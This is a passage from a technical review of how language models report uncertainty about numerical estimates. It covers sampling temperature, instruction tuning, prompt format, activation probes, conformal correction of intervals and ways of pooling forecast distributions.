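The second and third rows start from the same probabilities for all six numbers but differ because temperature acts on each token separately. With one token per digit, a low temperature first makes "5" less likely relative to "4", which has the combined probability of all the numbers that start with 4. With one token per number, 40, 41 and 42 are separate alternatives to 50, and none is as far ahead of 50 as "4" is of "5". Two models with identical distributions at a temperature of 1 could therefore have different spreads at any other temperature, just because they divide numbers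 into tokens differently.

Researchers can also confuse the distribution they sampled from with the one given by the reported token probabilities. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that common software, including OpenAI's interface, typically returns token probabilities for a temperature of 1, whatever temperature it used to pick the tokens. In the example, someone who sampled at a temperature of 0.5 would get answers with a standard deviation of 1.8, while the reported probabilities would imply one of 3.2.

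Raising the temperature does not reliably produce the right spread. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* tested Qwen3 models on drawing from a stated uniform or normal distribution, at temperatures from 0 to 2 and with various kinds of truncation. No setting came close to passing a statistical test. Samples from the normal distribution tended to cluster roughly half a standard deviation on either side of the mean instead of at the mean. Raising the temperature further, up to 10, produced more extremely large numbers and many replies with no usable number.

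Requeima and colleagues, on the other hand, found that temperature and top-p made surprisingly little difference to how well LLM Processes performed. The spread may still have changed, because moderate changes in spread are easy to miss. If errors follow a bell curve, a distribution that ought to be 20% wider loses only about 0.04 on the log score.

Truncation usually had a modest effect in Ansari's measurements. He asked for a random whole number from 1 to 30 and measured the distance from a uniform distribution, meaning the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform. At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 typically added 0.035 to this distance. That is small for a random number but could matter for a 90% interval, which depends on the outer 10% of the distribution, because truncation removes the least likely tokens and can do so at every digit.

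In one extreme case, at a temperature of 0.7, the same truncation left Qwen3-0.6B with only 5 of the 30 numbers it could otherwise produce. On a different machine, with the same weights and settings, 11 remained. Ansari attributes the difference to rounding, which can push a number just above or below the cutoff.

Tokenisation also affects how well a model forecasts. GPT-3's tokeniser splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, so changing one digit can change the whole split. Gruver and colleagues got better forecasts from GPT-3 by putting spaces between the digits, which gave each digit its own token. The spaces made Llama-2's forecasts worse, because its tokeniser already gave each digit its own token.

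### Training that narrows the answers

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, has a much larger effect than truncation. Ansari compared 15 open models before and after tuning, and all 15 moved further from uniform when choosing a random number from 1 to 30. For Gemma 3 4B, the distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum possible, because the tuned version nearly always chose 17. Tuned models also almost never chose the lowest or highest number allowed, while base models chose them about a third as often as other numbers.

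The tuned models differed in which number they gave most often, and the base version did not predict that number. Pooling answers from several tuned models would therefore widen the spread, but some of the spread would come from these differences.

Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2 at several stages of its training, measuring how far its repeated choices were from distributions stated in the prompt, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was 0.24 for the base model and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three successive stages of tuning. More training alone doesn't explain the increase. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code, was slightly closer to the targets than its base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the instruction-tuned version was much further away, at 0.54.

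They also varied the amount of tuning directly, by adding only part of the difference between the base and tuned weights. The distance grew as they added more, and it grew further when they went 25% beyond the released OLMo-2 model. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark for repeated outputs, likewise identifies post-training as a key cause in its review of earlier research.

Random choices are a clean test because no information could justify always answering 17. Estimates are harder to interpret because, if tuning narrowed the answers to the airport question, the tuned model might have more information about airports.

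Forecasts with known outcomes can settle that, and the early evidence is against tuned models. Gruver and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a clearly worse CRPS than GPT-3 on the Darts series, though GPT-4 also split numbers into tokens less conveniently. The chat versions of Llama-2 usually forecast worse than the base versions too, even though both use the same tokens. These models are several generations old, and the later success of Direct Prompt shows that tuned models can produce useful ensembles when their task is to continue data.

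### Rewording the question

Users who can't change the temperature can still change the prompt. In their survey experiment with GPT-4o, Jang and colleagues also varied the order of the options, the phrasing, and where the description of the simulated respondent appeared. They measured the variety of repeated answers by their entropy, which is zero if the answer is always the same and 0.69 if two answers each appear half the time.

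Rewording the prompt raised the entropy by 0.417, while raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 raised it by 0.069. For a model that had always given the same answer, the first increase would mean giving a second answer about 15% of the time, and the second increase about 1% of the time. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening of the prompt added 0.003, so the variety came from changes a reader would notice.

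It's less clear whether this extra variety reflects uncertainty. One encouraging sign is that rewording moved the pooled answers of Qwen3-8B closer to the distribution the model gave when asked to describe the population, and they ended up nearer to that than to a uniform distribution. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) offers some further support. It describes an experiment in which Gemma-2-27B judged whether each feature in a dataset raises or lowers the chance of some outcome, such as a high income. The researchers used these judgments as priors for a statistical model, and set the uncertainty of each prior in one of two ways. Variation across paraphrases led to better predictions than the entropy of the token probabilities, with an average AUC of 0.714 against 0.661. (AUC measures how well predictions rank cases, and 0.5 is chance.)

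Rewording can't reveal an error that every version of the question shares, as with Zou and Liu's regression priors. It can also add variation unrelated to next year's traffic. If one version asks about "the airport" and another about "an airport of this kind", some answers will be about different quantities.

### Reading the spread from a model's activations

Piskorz and colleagues also tried to recover the whole sampled distribution, not just the order of magnitude, from Llama-2-7B's activations. They gave the model synthetic series of 3 to 40 numbers, such as noisy sine waves, and sampled its next value 100 times for each series. Small networks called probes then used the activations of the last eight layers at the end of the series to predict seven quantiles of the 100 samples, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

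Each probe first predicts the order of magnitude and then the value on that scale, so that large numbers don't dominate training. The quantiles use the pinball loss, with the model's samples in place of real outcomes.

On new series of the same kind, the probes' 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the samples, depending on the scale of the numbers, and their 95% intervals contained 95.4% to 96.1%. Individual quantiles were less accurate, especially in the tails. For series with values between about −1 and 1, the average error was 0.05 for the median but 0.40 for the 5th and 95th percentiles. Intervals can evidently contain the right share of samples on average even when their ends are often misplaced.

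Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar data. Piskorz and colleagues tested the probes on real series from 31 datasets, with these results for 90% intervals:

| Training data for the probe | Samples inside the interval |
| --- | --- |
| Other series from the same datasets | 88.5% |
| Real series from different datasets | 82.1% |
| Synthetic series only | 67.7% |

The last two probes' intervals would have to be about 1.2 and 1.7 times as wide, by the bell-curve calculation used for stated intervals. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty was the range of magnitudes in the real data, from thousandths to trillions.

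A probe is faster than sampling. Reading one estimate from the activations took 0.034 seconds, compared with 1.59 seconds to generate one number and 3.28 seconds to generate 100 numbers. But someone has to generate samples to train the probe, and has to train a new probe for each model. The method also requires access to the activations, so people outside a company can't use it on that company's commercial models.

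All of these coverage figures measure how often the intervals contain the model's own samples, not how often they contain the real next value. Piskorz and colleagues compared point predictions with the real next value and found the probe almost as accurate as the average of the model's samples, but they did not make this comparison for the quantiles. If a model's answers about the airport ran from 38 to 43 million, a probe that predicted those answers perfectly would report that range, which excludes 58 million.

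A probe trained on samples also reproduces any effect the sampling settings had on their spread. These probes were trained on samples drawn at a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.95, so their distributions lack the tails that top-p truncation removed.

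## Does the same model report a different uncertainty when the format changes?

A forecaster with one settled view of next year's airport traffic would give compatible answers in every format. The interval of 30 to 55 million, the five quantiles, and the mean of 41 million with a standard deviation of 7.5 million describe nearly the same distribution. Comparing separate studies can't show whether language models are this consistent. Most of the intervals Vivalt collected had good coverage and those Hobor and colleagues collected had very poor coverage, but the two studies used different questions, different wording and mostly different models.

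### What a fair comparison needs

To compare formats, a researcher has to ask the same model the same questions in each one and score all the answers the same way. The researcher often has to convert answers first, for example from a mean and standard deviation into an interval, and the result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

The test also needs repeated calls in each format. With the same prompt, a model may give an interval for the airport that is 25 million wide on one call and 31 million wide on the next. An interval 30 million wide in another format would then be within the variation between calls, so it wouldn't show that the format had an effect.

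The number of questions also matters, since even 200 can leave a difference between formats hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose that over 200 questions, coverage is 70% in one format and 76% in another. If the true value falls only inside the second format's interval on 26 questions and only inside the first's on 14, the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points.

The researcher should also measure width and centre separately, since either can change the coverage. Ideally, the amount of reasoning would stay the same across formats. Asking a model to justify five quantiles makes it write much more than asking for two bounds, and the extra reasoning could change the answer regardless of the format.

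### Parameters, quantiles, or a mean and standard deviation

In OpenEstimate, Renda and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini, a reasoning model, to express distributions as parameters, five quantiles, or a mean and standard deviation. In the October 2025 version of the paper, they report that the format affected calibration, mainly by changing the width of the distributions. o4-mini was best calibrated when it gave parameters, and GPT-4o when it gave quantiles. In the April 2026 revision, they instead conclude that none of the settings they varied, including the format, had a consequential effect.

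Renda and colleagues originally fixed the family of distributions as normal or beta, but in the revision the model chooses among normal, lognormal and beta. The original parameter prompt also required the model to propose at least three pairs of parameters and compare the intervals they imply. The revised prompt instead requires an explanation and includes a long warning about the logarithmic scale of the lognormal parameters. Comparing intervals draws attention to their width, so that exercise, rather than the parameters themselves, may have helped o4-mini in the first version.

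The main measure of calibration changed too. The first version relied on a quartile calibration error, which adds up how far the shares of true values in the four equally probable parts were from 25%. The revision moves this measure to an appendix and mainly uses CRPS, which is much less sensitive to width. Here is what happens to a model with good central estimates and normally distributed errors if it states half the standard deviation it should:

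| Measure | Correct width | Half the correct width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90% | 59% |
| Quartile calibration error | 0 | 0.47 |
| Expected CRPS, relative to the best possible | 1 | 1.08 |

A format could therefore halve a model's stated uncertainty and raise its CRPS by only 8%. This may partly explain why the revision found so little, although its appendix also reports the format's effect on quartile error and standard deviation.

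The quartile error is never negative, so chance alone raises it above zero. A perfectly calibrated model would average about 0.16 with 74 health questions and about 0.21 with 43 job questions, so small differences between formats are hard to interpret. The error also doesn't show whether the distributions have the wrong width or the wrong centre. For example, if 40% of the true values fall in each outer part and 10% in each inner part, the distributions are too narrow and the error is 0.6. The error is also 0.6 if 40% fall in each of the lower two parts and 10% in each of the upper two, although the distributions are then too high.

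Another difficulty is that the prompts contain different sample answers. A model might copy the relative width of a sample, and that would look like an effect of the format. These are the 90% intervals that the samples in the revised prompts state or imply:

| Family | Sample in the quantile prompt | Sample in the mean and standard deviation prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lognormal | Home prices, 280 to 680 thousand dollars | Business revenue, 86 to 534 thousand dollars |
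| Beta | Completed purchases, 55% to 80% | Preference for tea, 52% to 68% |

In the lognormal samples, the upper end is 2.4 times the lower end for home prices but 6.2 times for revenue. A model that copied these samples would look more confident in the quantile format, but copying the beta samples would make it look less confident in that format. The parameter prompt has no complete sample answer, but it gives 0.2 to 1.0 as the typical range for the lognormal *σ*, so the upper end could be about 2 to 27 times the lower end.

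Answers in all three formats are also fitted to one of the same three distribution families, so the fitted distribution could not have two separate peaks even if a model's quantiles described them. The comparison therefore shows whether it matters which numbers a model gives to describe a standard curve, but it leaves out the main advantage of quantiles, which is that they do not require a standard curve.

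Format may still affect the width of these two models' predictive distributions, but rewriting the prompt was apparently enough to make the effect inconsequential. The original pattern was also no basis for recommending one format in general, since each model did best with a different one.

### Stated intervals and token probabilities

Epstein and colleagues found a much larger difference between GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals and intervals they built from its token probabilities. For each Fermi question, they had the model answer with just a whole number, the power of ten, and recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They kept the tokens that were whole numbers and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. Then they selected numbers from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeded the nominal level. The interval ran from the lowest to the highest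 of the selected numbers.

| Nominal level | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated | Interval score, token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Coverage improved at every level, but the interval score got worse at the 90% level, so the intervals must have become much wider. Epstein and colleagues do not report widths, but the scores give a rough idea of them. The penalty for a miss doubles between the 90% and 95% levels, from 20 to 40 for each power of ten. If the intervals were the same at both levels, the score would rise by exactly the penalty included in the 90% score.

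For the token probabilities, the score rises by 19.4, which leaves about 13.9 of the original 33.3 for the width. For the stated intervals, it rises by 27.7, which leaves almost nothing for the width. These estimates are crude because the intervals changed somewhat between levels, but they suggest that using token probabilities reduced penalties by about 8 points and increased width by about 14. An interval 14 powers of ten wide could run from a thousand to a hundred quadrillion. At the 99% level, each power of ten by which an interval misses adds a 200-point penalty, so even intervals this wide improve the score.

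The way the intervals were built can produce these widths, because a single unlikely number can add many powers of ten. Suppose the model gives "6" a probability of 60%, "7" 25% and "15" 6%, with less for every other number. These three together exceed 90%, so the interval runs from 10⁶ to 10¹⁵, although the model gave almost no probability to anything from 10⁸ to 10¹⁴.

Epstein and colleagues also describe tuning a temperature for the token probabilities on 500 training questions, choosing the one that minimised the interval score averaged over all levels. Scores at the 99% level are several times larger than those at 90%, so this procedure would favour a temperature that works well at 99% and makes the 90% intervals too wide. It is unclear from the paper whether the published results use this temperature. If they do, the paper compares tuned probabilities with untuned intervals.

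The model could also reason briefly before stating an interval, whereas the token probabilities came from the first token of its reply, before any reasoning. Epstein and colleagues suggest in an appendix that reasoning itself narrows a model's distribution, because each chain of reasoning leads towards one answer. If so, some of the extra spread in the token probabilities comes from skipping the reasoning, and an interval stated without reasoning might have been wider too.

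Token probabilities also depend on the prompt, so they aren't a neutral measure of a model's underlying uncertainty. The best evidence comes from trivia and exam questions, not continuous quantities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models, kept each answer fixed, and computed its token probability after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a short guess and a stated probability.

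The prompt also changed how the answers ranked. The AUC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt. The AUC for the models' stated confidence was 0.702, so which method looked better depended on the prompt. The better method clearly switched in eight of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

Most of this change came from the instruction to reply with only a short guess, and much less from the request for a probability. This is probably because a model may begin its reply to a bare question with words like "The capital is", which leaves little probability for replies that begin with the answer itself. Similarly, if a model is likely to begin its reply with "The airport", the first token "40" will have a low probability even if the model would almost always go on to answer 40 million. The whole-number instruction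 in FermiEval should prevent most of this, but a different instruction might still have produced different intervals.

For time series, the format may not fully explain why the improved version of Direct Prompt did better than LLM Processes, because that version also constrains what the model can write.

### One estimate or several

Asking for several weighted estimates is a simple way to get a distribution from a single reply. Averaging the estimates might also give a more accurate answer than asking for one directly. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this in a series of experiments, most with hypotheses fixed in advance.

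One experiment used 50 questions about factual quantities. Before answering, the model was shown an anchor, a number that the prompt attributed to a random-number generator, and was asked whether the true value was higher or lower. The anchor was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. For an airport with 40 million passengers, the anchors would be 60 million and about 27 million. The model then gave either one number or five estimates with weights adding up to 1, which Jhang combined into a weighted average.

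The anchoring index compares the model's estimates after the high and low anchors. It is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the estimates differed by the same factor as the anchors, which is 2.25. These are the results, with 95% intervals for the change:

| Model | Index with one number | Change with five weighted estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.05) |
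| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.04 (−0.04 to 0.15) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | −0.05 (−0.10 to −0.003) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.16 (−0.78 to 1.13) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.61 (−1.96 to 0.72) |

The only planned test was on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it showed no significant change. There was hardly any anchoring to remove, because Sonnet's single estimates were only about 1.6% higher after the high anchor than after the low one. Sonnet had answered 70% of the questions correctly in a preliminary round, and a random number should not change an answer the model can already recall. Qwen3-8B appeared to benefit greatly from giving five estimates, but its results varied so much between questions that this could easily be chance.

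The experiment is a weak test of calibration, because a single number has no width to compare with the spread of the five estimates. The spreads still differed considerably between models. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the median standard deviation was 0.14 for Sonnet, 0.09 for Qwen3-8B and 0.04 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort. For a best guess of 40 million passengers, Sonnet's would be about 5.7 million and Gemini's about 1.5 million. Qwen3-8B's spread was narrower than Sonnet's even though it is a much smaller model and presumably knew fewer of the answers.

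### Asking for weights and using them

If five weighted estimates give a different answer from a direct question, asking for weights may have changed the estimates the model writes, or applying the weights may have changed the average. With estimates of 30, 36, 40, 45 and 55 million and weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.1, the weighted average is 40.95 million and the plain average is 41.2 million, so applying the weights barely changes the average.

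Jhang separated the two effects in a later experiment with four models. The tasks were not about open-ended quantities. Some asked for a probability that the model could calculate with Bayes' rule. Others asked for a combined success rate in two groups, with the prompt giving either the success rates or the failure rates. Every question had an exact answer. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

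| What the model gave | Bayes problems | Combined success rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| One answer after arithmetic steps | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Asking the model for weights raised the error by 2.8 points on the Bayes problems and 2.1 points on the success rates. It also widened the gap between answers to the success and failure versions of the same question by 3.9 points. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates reduced these errors by less than 0.1 point, so the harm arose while the model was writing its estimates.

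In the table, several estimates appear better than one for the success rates only because of Gemma 4 26B, whose error fell by 31.5 points when it gave weighted estimates instead of one answer. Without Gemma, weighted estimates were on average 2.8 points worse than one answer. Arithmetic steps nearly eliminated the error, which is a more reliable result. A format may increase error by leading a model to list plausible values when it should be calculating.

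Other small changes to the format had mixed effects. When models had to express a probability on a scale from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100, their average error rose by 6.8 to 11.5 points. Giving a single best estimate before listing the others made no clear difference, changing the average error by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval of −1.6 to 1.4. A smaller pilot had suggested that this order, combined with listing the estimates from lowest to highest, could cut GPT-4o-mini's error from 19.3 to 7.3 points. The pilot had only four questions per format, and the larger test used other models.

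### Separate questions and joint questions

A user can ask for several points on a CDF in one call or in separate calls. Jhang tested a related choice by asking models for the probability of a statement and of that statement combined with another. The combination can't be more likely than the statement alone, but with separate calls, Qwen3-8B rated it 13 points more likely on average, and gpt-oss-120b 9.6 points. For the airport, the same mistake would be giving a higher probability to more than 50 million passengers than to more than 45 million.

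The average excess disappeared when the models gave all probabilities in one call. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had no average excess even with separate calls, but their answers still shifted by 2.3 to 3.4 points between formats. A joint question makes the constraint visible to the model, so better consistency doesn't necessarily mean more accurate probabilities.

Separate calls were slightly more accurate for three mutually exclusive options, a task that resembles dividing a quantity's range into three bins, although the options were not numeric ranges. When the models had to give all three probabilities in one call and make them add up to 100%, the average error was 8.7 points. It fell to 7.4 when the prompt dropped the 100% requirement and Jhang rescaled the answers afterwards, and to 7.0 with separate calls. The 0.4-point difference between the last two could easily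 be chance. The improvement from dropping the requirement is better supported, though it did not clearly help the models pick the right option. Even without the requirement, the three probabilities added up to about 101% on average.

### Confidence and choices

The remaining comparisons concern confidence in factual or mathematical answers, and choices among destinations. They don't involve continuous quantities, but they show how much a model's reported uncertainty can differ between two formats.

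Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, had five small Qwen2.5 models express confidence in their answers in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a label from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. The formats agreed at most weakly. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and decisions, and 0.25 between labels and decisions. If the formats measured the same thing, the models should have given confident labels to the answers they rated highly, and passed less often on those questions.

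The correlations with the confidence numbers are low partly because those numbers hardly varied. The models gave 87% of 15,000 answers a confidence of 90 or higher, yet they passed on 26.8% of those answers. Under the stated scoring, passing makes sense only if the chance of being right is below two thirds, so these decisions were inconsistent with the confidence the models reported.

On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had both scores, agreement among repeated answers had about twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution measures how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones. This supports sampling, but only for short factual answers and calculations.

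In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) compared stated and sampled distributions. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a list of 300 airports and asked where a traveller leaving Indianapolis would go. When asked for a whole distribution, the model spread the probability over about 35 destinations, with roughly half on the top five. When asked for one destination per call, it named Chicago O'Hare in all 300 calls at a temperature of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it named O'Hare 97% of the time and Midway, also in Chicago, the other 3%.

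The distributions from the two formats differed about as much as those from different models. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the formats was 0.42 to 0.44, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. Between Llama models of different sizes, the divergence between stated distributions was 0.36 to 0.50. Changing the traveller's description or the departure airport shifted them by only 0.13 to 0.33. However, the comparison between formats covers only one model and one departure airport, and the two requests arguably have different correct answers, because a model asked for one destination can sensibly name the most likely one every time.

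### One belief or several?

These results could mean that a model has a single underlying distribution for a quantity, and each format distorts how the model reports it. They could also mean that the model has no fixed distribution until it starts to answer, in which case the format helps determine the distribution.

If each format distorted a model's stated uncertainty in a constant way, ranking the questions by uncertainty would give the same order in every format. A model that is less sure about the airport than about the price of petrol would give a relatively wider forecast for the airport in every format. One correction per format would make the answers agree, and the central estimates would stay roughly the same.

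The first version of OpenEstimate fits this picture, because the format mainly changed the width. FermiEval partly fits it too, because GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities gave some probability to many values outside its stated intervals, so the narrow intervals did not reflect the full range of those probabilities. But the token probabilities came before any reasoning, and the distribution may have changed by the time the model stated an interval.

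The results on confidence are harder to reconcile with a constant distortion. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing the prompt altered the order of the token probabilities, which no fixed rescaling can do. The weak correlations that Ghosh and colleagues found are also evidence against a constant distortion, though noise could explain some of them. If numbers and labels each had a correlation of 0.35 with one underlying view, and were otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other would be only about 0.12. Repeating each format would help separate noise from a view created by the format, because only the noise would change from call to call.

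Jhang's experiment with weights gives the clearest evidence that a format can shape an answer as the model produces it, since the same estimates had almost the same error whether or not the weights were applied. However, the model could calculate the answers to those tasks. The request for weights may have disrupted that calculation, and a model may not do a comparable calculation when it estimates next year's airport traffic.

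For quantities, the central estimate seems fairly stable across formats, while the width seems to depend more on how someone asks. Consistent with this, Qin and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.4's coverage changed by 7 points depending on whether the prompt specified a 90% confidence level. But the direct comparisons of width come from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, which are all old, and newer models may be more consistent.

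Some format effects seen in people also appear in models. People who give a 90% interval often say afterwards that it is much less than 90% likely to contain the answer, and the Qwen models similarly chose to pass on answers they had given a confidence of 90 or more. In both people and models, giving a best estimate before the other values made little difference. None of these experiments tested the largest effect found in people, who are less overconfident when they judge an interval than when they produce one. The nearest parallel is the choice between asking for quantiles and asking for probabilities at fixed values.

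The benefit of a format seems to carry over less reliably between models than between groups of people. The judging format reduced people's overconfidence in several experiments with different participants, but in OpenEstimate's first version the best format depended on the model. Asking for several weighted estimates helped Gemma greatly on the success rates while making the other models slightly worse on average. Someone who finds a format that works well for one model would therefore have to test it again before using it with another.

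## Can the reported distributions be corrected afterwards or improved by training?

No prompt has reliably given models' intervals the right width. But a researcher who knows how far a model's past intervals missed can widen the next ones to match. Conformal prediction does this without needing access to the model's internals or assuming that errors follow a bell curve. A researcher with access to the model's weights can also train it to give better distributions.

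### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The method needs the model's intervals for *n* questions whose answers are already known.

1. Score each interval by how far the truth lies outside it, $s_i=\max(l_i-y_i,\;y_i-u_i)$. The score is negative if the truth is inside.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score in position $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
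4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount.

Suppose a planner has a model's 90% intervals for 19 other airports. Twelve of them contained the true traffic, and the other seven missed by 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 11 million passengers. The position is 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 7 million. Extending the original interval of 30 to 55 million by 7 million at each end gives 23 to 62 million, which contains the actual traffic of 58 million.

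The method works because, if the new airport is like the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks among the 19 past scores and its own. In 18 cases out of 20 it will be no larger than the 18th smallest past score, so the widened interval has a 90% chance of containing the truth. With 19 past questions, widening by even the largest score guarantees only 19/20, or 95%. A 99% target needs at least 99 past questions.

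The 90% is an average over possible sets of past questions, and a small set gives a noisy correction. With 19 questions, the planner's actual coverage on future airports will be between about 77% and 98% nine times out of ten. With 500 questions, the range is about 88% to 92%.

If the model's intervals had been too wide, the 18th score would have been negative and the same steps would have narrowed them.

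### Adding a fixed amount or scaling the width

Widening the interval by 7 million passengers on each side is reasonable for a large airport but absurd for a small one. If the model's interval for a regional airport is 3 to 5 million, the corrected interval is −4 to 12 million.

The alternative is to score each error relative to the stated width, by dividing the distance between the truth and the model's best guess by the width of the interval. If the 18th smallest of these scores is 0.9, the new interval extends 0.9 widths either side of the best guess. For the large airport, with a best guess of 40 million, the new interval is 17.5 to 62.5 million. For the regional one, with a best guess of 4 million, it is 2.2 to 5.8 million. This version suits questions on different scales, but it makes every interval symmetric, so the large airport's interval no longer extends further above the best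 guess than below it.

Epstein and colleagues used the additive version in FermiEval, where it makes more sense because the answers are powers of ten. Adding 2 to an exponent multiplies the bound by 100, whatever the size of the quantity. They calculated the correction from 500 questions and applied it to 500 others, and coverage came close to the nominal level for all the models they corrected. The interval score, averaged over three models, fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at the 95% level and 59% at the 99% level. (The 54% improvement in their abstract matches GPT-4o-mini's alone, at the 99% level.)

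The corrected intervals may still be of little use. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini's average score at the 99% level was 109, measured in powers of ten. If exactly 1% of the intervals missed, each power of ten in the average miss added 2 to that score. So either the intervals were more than 50 powers of ten wide on average, or the misses were off by an average of almost 30 powers of ten.

Hobor and colleagues used the width-scaled version on their population statistics. For each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset, they calculated a correction from 30% of the answers and tested it on the rest. Coverage rose from at most 44% to near the 95% target for most combinations.

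Each dataset had 100 questions, so a correction used at most 30 answers. With 19 to 38 past answers and a 95% target, the position formula always selects the largest score. A single misread unit could therefore set the width of every other interval in the group. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 past answers, but 15 is too few to guarantee 95% coverage, since using the largest of 15 scores guarantees only 15/16, or about 94%.

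The intervals typically had to become 4 to 10 times as wide. For an estimate of 20%, an interval of 16.5% to 23.5% would become 6% to 34% at 4 times the width, and would run from below zero to 55% at 10 times.

### Where the correction stops working

The argument about ranks requires past and future questions to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Forecasting questions often aren't exchangeable. If errors follow a bell curve and next year's are 1.5 times as large as last year's, a correction that gave 90% coverage last year will give 73% next year. A correction based on the finance executives' forecasts in calm years would have been far too small in 2008.

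A language model may have seen the answers to the past questions during training. Its errors on them will then be small, and the correction will be too small for new questions. The past questions should therefore be ones whose answers became known after the model's training data ends. The forecasts used to fit the correction should also come from the same model and prompt as the forecasts being corrected, because a new version may have quite different errors.

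Even when the questions are exchangeable, conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average. Suppose a model always gives intervals of the same width, and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 million on the easier half of the questions and 10 million on the harder half. An additive correction that reaches 90% coverage overall covers practically all of the easier half but only 80% of the harder half. In QuantSightBench, coverage was much lower for large numbers than for small ones, and a single correction for all questions would probably leave a similar gap.

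The correction also doesn't help the model distinguish hard questions from easy ones. The additive version widens every interval by the same amount, and the scaled version multiplies the model's widths. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes the related criticism that a conformal procedure supplies calibration from outside the model. This isn't a problem for someone who only needs 90% coverage, but it matters more to someone who wants narrow intervals where the model's estimates are accurate and wide ones where they aren't.

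Widening both ends of an interval equally also leaves a wrong centre uncorrected. On the American health survey, models' estimates were mostly too low, so extending the lower end wastes half of the extra width. One remedy is to calculate a separate correction for each end.

### Pooling several answers

A user can also ask several times, or ask several models, and combine the distributions. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, which covers infectious disease forecasts, describes two main ways to combine them: averaging the probabilities at each value (a linear opinion pool) or averaging the values at each quantile level (Vincent averaging).

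The results can be very different. Suppose one answer is a normal distribution centred on 30 million passengers and another is centred on 50 million, each with a standard deviation of 5 million. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks, whose variance is the average variance plus the variance between the centres:

$$\sqrt{5^2+10^2}\approx 11.2.$$

Averaging the quantiles gives a single normal distribution centred on 40 million, with a standard deviation of 5 million.

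| | Average of probabilities | Average of quantiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | 11.2 million | 5 million |
| 90% interval | 23.6 to 56.4 million | 31.8 to 48.2 million |
| Chance of 35 to 45 million | 16% | 68% |

Each original answer gave 35 to 45 million a 16% chance, so the quantile average assigns a high probability to a range that had a low probability in both answers. Averaging probabilities is right if one of the answers is probably about correct and we don't know which.

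Quantile averaging makes more sense when every distribution is already calibrated and the centres differ only through noise. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* uses it because averaging the probabilities of calibrated forecasts produced distributions that were too wide. If two calibrated forecasters have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 million, the error of their midpoint has a standard deviation of about 3.5 million. Averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with a standard deviation of about 6.1 million, and averaging their quantiles gives 5 million, which is still too wide.

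However, such forecasters would disagree as much as the two answers above, by 20 million or more, only about once in 200 questions. A disagreement that large is a sign that at least one distribution is too narrow, which favours averaging the probabilities. Since language models' intervals are usually too narrow, averaging the probabilities seems the better default for uncorrected answers. It is better to pool the distributions first and then apply the conformal correction to the pooled interval, because correcting each model first and then averaging the probabilities would make the result too wide.

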